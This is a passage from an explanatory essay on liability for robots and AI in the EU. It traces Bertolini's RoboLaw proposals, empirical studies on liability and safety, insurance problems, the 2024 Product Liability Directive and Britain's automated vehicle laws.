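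Helland and Tabarrok also studied accidents, using a sample of 20,000 small aircraft between 1982 and 2003. They compared aircraft over 18 years old with younger ones before and after the law changed, adjusting for model and age. Losing the right to sue the manufacturer reduced the probability of an accident by about 11%, from a base of 7.4 accidents per 1,000 aircraft a year. A second test, using aircraft that turned 18 after 1994, gave almost the same result. When they pretended that the law had passed in 1987, the effect disappeared. *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a post by Tabarrok on the blog Marginal Revolution, gives their final estimate as 13.6%.

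Although this result seems more favourable to Bertolini than his claim that accidents did not increase, the study cannot show whether a manufacturer would design a new aircraft less carefully if it were exempt. The manufacturers had built the aircraft in the study at least 18 years before and could no longer change their design. Helland and Tabarrok chose the case for this reason, because they wanted to measure how owners and pilots behaved. They found that owners retired old aircraft sooner and that pilots flew less at night, wore seat belts more and filed more flight plans. In their theoretical model, manufacturers do invest less in safety when their liability falls.

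The owners and pilots probably became more careful because they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. Bertolini wants an insurer or a fund to compensate victims instead. This would remove much of that incentive to be careful, though a passenger in a self-driving car can do little to prevent a crash anyway.

Another aviation study gives more direct evidence of the chilling effect. In *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, Nelson and Drews (2008) found that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and they attribute a 90% fall in sales of new small aircraft to this increase. People kept flying old aircraft instead, which Nelson and Drews estimate raised the accident rate by 25 to 35% between 1981 and 2000. So liability can make people less safe if it stops them from replacing old products, much as Schellekens feared with cars.

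### Evidence from medical devices

Medical implants are closer to RoboLaw's prostheses than aircraft are. In 1990 Vitek, an American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt, and many patients with its implants sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Suppliers became reluctant to sell materials to any implant maker. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation*, compared implant patents with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out the jaw and breast implants at the centre of the lawsuits. Implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others.

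In 1998 Congress exempted from liability suppliers that provided only materials, and implant patenting recovered gradually after four or five years. But this exemption was much narrower than Bertolini's. The suppliers could easily stop selling to implant makers, because implants were a tiny part of their business, and the makers remained liable. The closest equivalent for robots would protect companies that sell general-purpose motors or sensors but keep the robot's producer liable.

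Galasso and Luo also cite evidence that liability can encourage innovation. A 1993 study by Viscusi and Moore found that large American companies with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research. Galasso and Luo found in 2017 that medical device patents fell in states that reduced doctors' liability. Doctors who fear lawsuits may want safer equipment, which gives companies a reason to invent it.

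In a later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) examined what happens when patients sue the device makers directly, using data on 45 leading companies from 1995 to 2020. During major litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, defendants were about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the same category. Other companies in that category also applied less often, though the drop was smaller. The effect did not spread to other categories, it ended soon after the litigation did, and the companies' patenting did not slow.

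They also studied a legal exemption similar to RoboLaw's safe harbour. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that federal law takes precedence over state liability law for devices that have passed the regulator's strictest review. Litigation over these devices then fell. They used this change to check their main result, and again found that less litigation went with more new products. So an exemption for certified robots could well bring more of them to market. But they also found that devices introduced during and after litigation were safer than earlier ones, which counts against Bertolini's claim that liability does little for safety.

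### Would exempt producers take less care?

Critics could object that a safe harbour gives producers less reason to prevent accidents. Bertolini replies that they would still have to meet strict standards before selling a robot, and that in a competitive market a company with a bad safety record would lose customers. Regulators could also impose sanctions on careless producers, and prosecutors could bring criminal charges.

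Reputation is a weak safeguard for some of the robots Schellekens had in mind. By his own account, surgical robots had only a few producers, so a hospital unhappy with one producer had few alternatives. He thought that market forces could replace product liability only where safety regulation was strong, and he did not expect strong regulation of self-driving cars soon.

Standards work better, but a producer has little financial reason to do more than they require. Suppose a spring costing 20 euros would keep the prosthetic hand closed in half of the failures. At the lower crash rate, it would save the company 126 euros per hand in expected liability under the 1985 Directive, so the company would fit it. Under the fixed levy, the spring would save nothing, so if the standard did not require it, the company might leave it out until the standards body learned of the problem and changed the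 rules.

Lawmakers could reduce this problem by charging a higher levy for hands that fail more often, though a new producer would have no failure record to base the levy on. They could also copy GARA and withdraw the exemption from any producer that hides safety information from the certifier. The company could still leave out the spring, but it would risk losing its protection if it concealed the failures.

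## From RoboLaw to risk management and the new EU directive, 2015 to 2026

Several of the 2014 proposals depended on insurance, but insurers did not know what to charge for covering a robot. Bertolini (2016), in *Insurance and Risk Management for Robotic Devices*, gives two reasons. New kinds of robot have no accident record, so nobody knows what harm they will cause or how often. And when a person and a machine act together, several liability rules may apply at once, so it is uncertain who will have to pay.

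Sant'Anna had run into this problem in 2010, when DustCart collected rubbish in Peccioli. The university already had a policy that covered its researchers' demonstrations worldwide, but it bought extra cover because the robot would work in an open street. The insurer had no data to calculate the price. Both sides could accept this for one supervised robot over eight weeks, but an insurer could not sell policies to thousands of households that way.

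Suppose an insurer wants to cover care homes that use the meal-carrying robot. It estimates that each robot will injure someone once every 100 to 1,000 years, and that each injury will cost 200,000 euros. The expected loss is then 200 to 2,000 euros per robot per year. The insurer also thinks courts might make the home, rather than the manufacturer, pay 20% to 80% of these losses. The right annual premium per robot could therefore be anywhere from 40 to 1,600 euros.

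If the law always made the home pay, the estimates would range from 200 to 2,000 euros. The cover would cost more, but the highest estimate would be ten times the lowest instead of forty times. Only experience can narrow the range further. To be 95% confident that a robot injures someone less than once in 1,000 years, the insurer would need about 3,000 robot-years without an accident.

Making insurance compulsory does not give insurers the accident data they lack. Italy's aviation authority required insurance for civilian drones in 2013. Palmerini and Bertolini describe the result in "Liability and Risk Management in Robotics", their chapter in *Digital Revolution*, edited by Schulze and Staudenmayer (2016). Insurers had to offer cover without knowing how often drones crashed or what damage they did, so they based premiums on factors such as the size and cash flow of the company flying the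 drone.

### Palmerini and Bertolini's joint chapter

Palmerini and Bertolini propose holding liable whoever can best identify the risks, manage them and keep administrative costs low. They point out that European countries already do something similar when they make a car's owner liable for an accident.

In one of their examples, a car driving itself through a town meets traffic it cannot handle. It asks the driver to take over, but the driver is distracted and reacts too late to avoid an accident. The driver was slow, and perhaps should not have used the automatic mode in a town. But the warning may have come too late, or perhaps the manufacturer should have made that mode unavailable there. In Italy, the victim can also claim from the owner, who may then sue the driver, the manufacturer or both. This helps the victim, but none of the three can know in advance who will bear the cost.

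For cars, Palmerini and Bertolini think compulsory insurance may be enough, because the cost can be spread among many owners. But the law would first have to settle whether the owner or the producer pays. For prostheses they prefer a no-fault fund, as Bertolini did in 2014.

In the chapter, Palmerini and Bertolini also introduce the idea that users could share anonymised data from their robots and receive maintenance, updates and safety monitoring in return. The data would help insurers set premiums, because the driver's age and address, which they partly use to price car insurance, will matter less as cars take over the driving. Anonymised data would be less useful after an accident, when the victim needs to know what one particular robot did. The producer would also learn more about how people use its robots, and Palmerini and Bertolini accept that this knowledge could increase its liability.

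They were also more careful than in 2014 about the American aircraft exemption, and acknowledged that manufacturers had made most of their safety decisions before it existed.

### What Parliament asked for in 2017

According to Sant'Anna Magazine's *From RoboLaw Project to the New European Regulation* (2016), the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee invited Bertolini to present his "risk management" approach, which focuses on the person who can "minimize risks and deal with negative impacts" rather than the person who was negligent. Parliament's resolution of February 2017 defines risk management in almost the same words. The drafters may well have taken the definition from Bertolini, but the resolution does not name a source for it.

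The European Parliament did not endorse risk management but asked the Commission to choose between it and strict liability. This is an odd choice, since Bertolini's later version of risk management makes the selected party strictly liable. Parliament also suggested that the longer someone had trained a robot, the greater that person's responsibility should be. If this applied to the victim's own claim, a court would have to work out how much of the robot's behaviour came from its training, and Bertolini wanted to spare victims such inquiries.

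Parliament was more definite about insurance. In an annex on what the new law should contain, it called for compulsory insurance, which producers might have to buy, and a fund for accidents that no policy covered. It wanted robot insurance to take account of everyone in the chain who might be responsible, unlike car insurance, which covers drivers' mistakes.

It also asked the Commission to consider limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a compensation fund or jointly bought insurance. One fund might cover all advanced robots, or each category might have its own. Contributors might pay once, when the robot went on sale, or regularly during its life. Each robot would have a registration number, so anyone could look up its fund and the limits on what it would pay.

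These options resemble the ones in the 2014 briefing, but limited liability would help producers much less, because Parliament mentioned limits only for property damage. The maker of the prosthetic hands worries mainly about a claim for 6 million euros after a car crash. Most of a claim that large would probably be for injuries, so a limit on property damage would hardly help.

The Commission never proposed the robotics directive that Parliament had asked for.

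### One party pays first

Bertolini developed the approach fully in a study for the Legal Affairs Committee, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2020). Lawmakers would first identify a class of machines with similar technology, uses and risks, then examine how existing law treats it. If the law already compensated victims well, they would leave it unchanged. If not, they would choose one party to hold liable, someone who benefits from the technology and is well placed to control the risk, insure against it and spread the cost.

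That party would be strictly liable and the "single entry point" for claims. The victim would not need to find out whether the sensor, the software or the user had failed. After paying, the liable party could seek recourse from whoever was responsible. It could also share the cost with its suppliers by contract or include it in the price.

Bertolini compares this single entry point for claims with EU consumer law. Someone who buys a faulty washing machine can demand a repair, a replacement or a refund from the shop, even though the shop did not make the machine. The shop can then claim against the manufacturer. But a refund costs the shop at most about what the customer paid, whereas an injury caused by a robot can cost many times the robot's price. The comparison therefore shows that a single entry point can be convenient, but not that a small company could afford to be one.

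As in 2014, Bertolini wants different rules for different machines and relies mainly on safety regulation and reputation, rather than liability, to make producers careful. But his approach no longer includes the safe harbour. In 2020 he allowed recourse, which he had wanted to rule out for certified cars in 2014, and was willing to make the producer the first party to be sued.

Bertolini's main concern had become the victim. He argues that if victims cannot afford to prove their claims, the companies that profit from a technology do not pay for the harm it does. He wants compensation to be prompt and full, but allows caps when a risk would otherwise be unmanageable. A cap conflicts with full compensation unless a fund pays the amount above it. He warns that compulsory insurance could have a chilling effect if insurers lack data, and suggests a no-fault fund for such cases.

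### The approach applied to cars

Bertolini applied the method to four classes of technology. He found the law on industrial robots adequate, because injured workers can claim from their employer or from social insurance whatever caused the accident. He thought the law on drones only needed to be more uniform. For AI used in medical diagnosis, he wanted to protect doctors and make the hospital or the producer liable. He also wanted a new EU law for automated cars, but he considered only cars that still sometimes need a driver.

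Owners of such cars must already have insurance that pays other people, including passengers. But traffic law and product liability law overlap, so it is unclear which party bears which risk. A black box helps, but most victims cannot afford an expert to interpret the data. Bertolini expected that if the EU did nothing, countries would pass conflicting laws, as Germany and Britain had begun to do. He also thought that reforming the 1985 Directive would take too long and leave national differences in place.

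He therefore wanted an EU law that made either the owner or the producer strictly liable, but did not say which. In his view, the choice need not affect who ultimately pays, because a liable producer can insure itself and raise the price of the car. But he thought the choice might affect which kind of car succeeds, one with no human driver or one that people can also drive.

The choice between holding the producer or the owner liable matters when accidents turn out to be more common than expected. Suppose a car causes an average of 150 euros of liability a year and lasts 15 years. A liable producer adds 2,250 euros to the price, while a liable owner pays an insurer 150 euros a year, so the total is the same. If accidents then prove twice as common as expected, the owner's insurer can charge 300 euros the next year, but a producer that has already sold 100,000 cars cannot charge those customers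 more and faces an unexpected bill of 225 million euros.

Making owners liable therefore does more to reduce the chilling effect, at least if their insurers cannot recover the money from the producer. But making the producer liable gives it a stronger reason to fix the fault, which it can often do by updating every car's software. The owner's insurer is better at spreading this risk and the producer is better at reducing it, so Bertolini's criteria do not determine whether the owner or the producer should be liable.

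### One law for every product, or one for each class

The European Commission had preferred a law that treats all products alike. Bertolini reports that the Commission evaluated the 1985 Directive in 2018 and found it "relevant and future-proof". An advantage of a general law is that it covers new machines before anyone has defined a class for them.

Bertolini replies that the Directive applies to every product in theory but not in practice. The cases that reached court mostly involved simple products, very serious harm, such as from medicines, or businesses that could afford to sue. People with small claims about complicated machines rarely used the Directive. He adds that countries have always had separate rules for road accidents and medical malpractice, and he doesn't see the use of AI in both cars and hospitals as a reason to merge them.

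The court cases are weaker evidence than he suggests. They show that few people sued over advanced products, but some victims may have settled out of court or had no need to sue. In about a fifth of the roughly 800 cases in the evaluation, courts relied on other law, usually contract law.

Separate rules also create disputes about which class a robot belongs to. Suppose a robot carries meals inside a care home and fetches shopping from across the road. If the home is liable for care robots and the producer for vehicles, someone the robot hits on the pavement may not know whom to sue. Bertolini had argued that "robot" was too vague to base a law on, and some of his own classes could have the same problem.

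### The 2024 Directive

EU lawmakers kept a general law. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a new product liability directive and a separate AI Liability Directive. The AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove causation in fault-based claims under national law, but would not have introduced strict liability. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI proposal because it foresaw no agreement. National law therefore still decides most claims against the owners and users of robots.

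The new product liability law, Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the 2024 Directive), applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It settles an old dispute by treating software as a product, whether it comes inside a robot or separately. The exception is free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity.

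These rules would help the visitor who broke her hip because a care robot had adapted to slow walkers. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the robot was defective if the manufacturer refuses, if the robot failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its causal link to her injury, was likely. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

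The manufacturer could previously argue that the robot became defective only after sale, by learning in the home. Courts must now consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it is safe enough. A manufacturer also remains liable for later defects caused by software or updates under its control, or by its failure to supply a necessary safety update.

However, the manufacturer keeps the development risk defence, so the visitor could still lose if nobody could have discovered the problem. The defence is narrower for products that remain under the manufacturer's control after sale, because knowledge gained during that period counts too. Countries that had abolished the defence may continue without it, but others may abolish it only for particular kinds of product and only if the public interest justifies this. Bertolini had listed abolishing the defence among the reforms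 that would bring product liability law closer to his approach.

National law may no longer cap a producer's total liability or otherwise limit what a producer owes a victim under the Directive. The 500-euro threshold for property damage has also gone, so the maker of the prosthetic hands would have to pay even for small losses such as the broken eggs.

In July 2025 Bertolini completed another study on AI and civil liability for the Legal Affairs Committee. He again wanted a single party to be strictly liable, but now proposed this for operators of high-risk AI systems in general. In 2020 he had rejected the distinction between high and low risk because nobody had the data to draw it. The EU's AI Act had since defined high-risk systems, so lawmakers could use that definition, but the accident data was still missing.

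### Britain makes the insurer pay first

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 adopted a version of the first option that Bertolini had considered for cars in 2014. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victims. As Bertolini notes, this includes people using the car as well as those outside it. The insurer can then claim against anyone else who is liable, such as the manufacturer.

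Suppose the car brakes too late and injures both its owner and a cyclist. The insurer pays both without either having to prove that the car was defective. If the accident happened because the owner ignored an update they knew was critical to safety, the policy may exclude the owner's injuries. The insurer must still pay the cyclist, but may be able to recover the money from the owner.

This gives the victim a single entry point, as Bertolini recommended in 2020. It also gives manufacturers no exemption for certified cars, so on recourse it follows Schellekens rather than Bertolini's 2014 proposal.

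The rule took effect in April 2021, but only for cars that the government had listed as able to drive themselves safely. The government listed none in the first four years, so there was no evidence from that period on whether insurers would use recourse as sparingly as Schellekens hoped. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 kept the insurer's duty to pay and provided for a new authorisation system, which the government planned to have fully in place in the second half of 2027.

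### What became of the proposals

The table compares the proposals with later law. Many other lawyers and officials were working on the same problems, so a match does not mean that RoboLaw caused the change.

| Proposal | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Treat robots as products | Adopted. The 2024 Directive also covers software. |
| Write detailed safety standards for each class of robot | Incomplete. In 2020 Bertolini still found the rules underdeveloped in some fields. |
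| Give victims access to a robot's data | Adopted in part. Courts can order disclosure, but the victim must first make a plausible case. |
| Require insurance for robots | Adopted for self-driving cars in Britain. EU motor insurance also covers automated cars, but the EU has no general duty to insure robots. |
| Pay victims from a no-fault fund for prostheses | Never tried at EU level. The 2024 Directive allows national funds for victims who cannot recover from any producer because none is liable or able to pay. |
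| Exempt the producers of certified robots | Rejected. Breaking a mandatory safety rule can count against a producer, but certification does not protect it. |
| Cap producers' liability | Rejected. The 2024 Directive removed the existing option. |
| Make some robots legal persons | Rejected by Parliament in 2020. |
| Choose one strictly liable party for each class | Never tried as a general EU method. Under the 2024 Directive, several companies may be liable for the same harm, and the victim can choose which to sue. |
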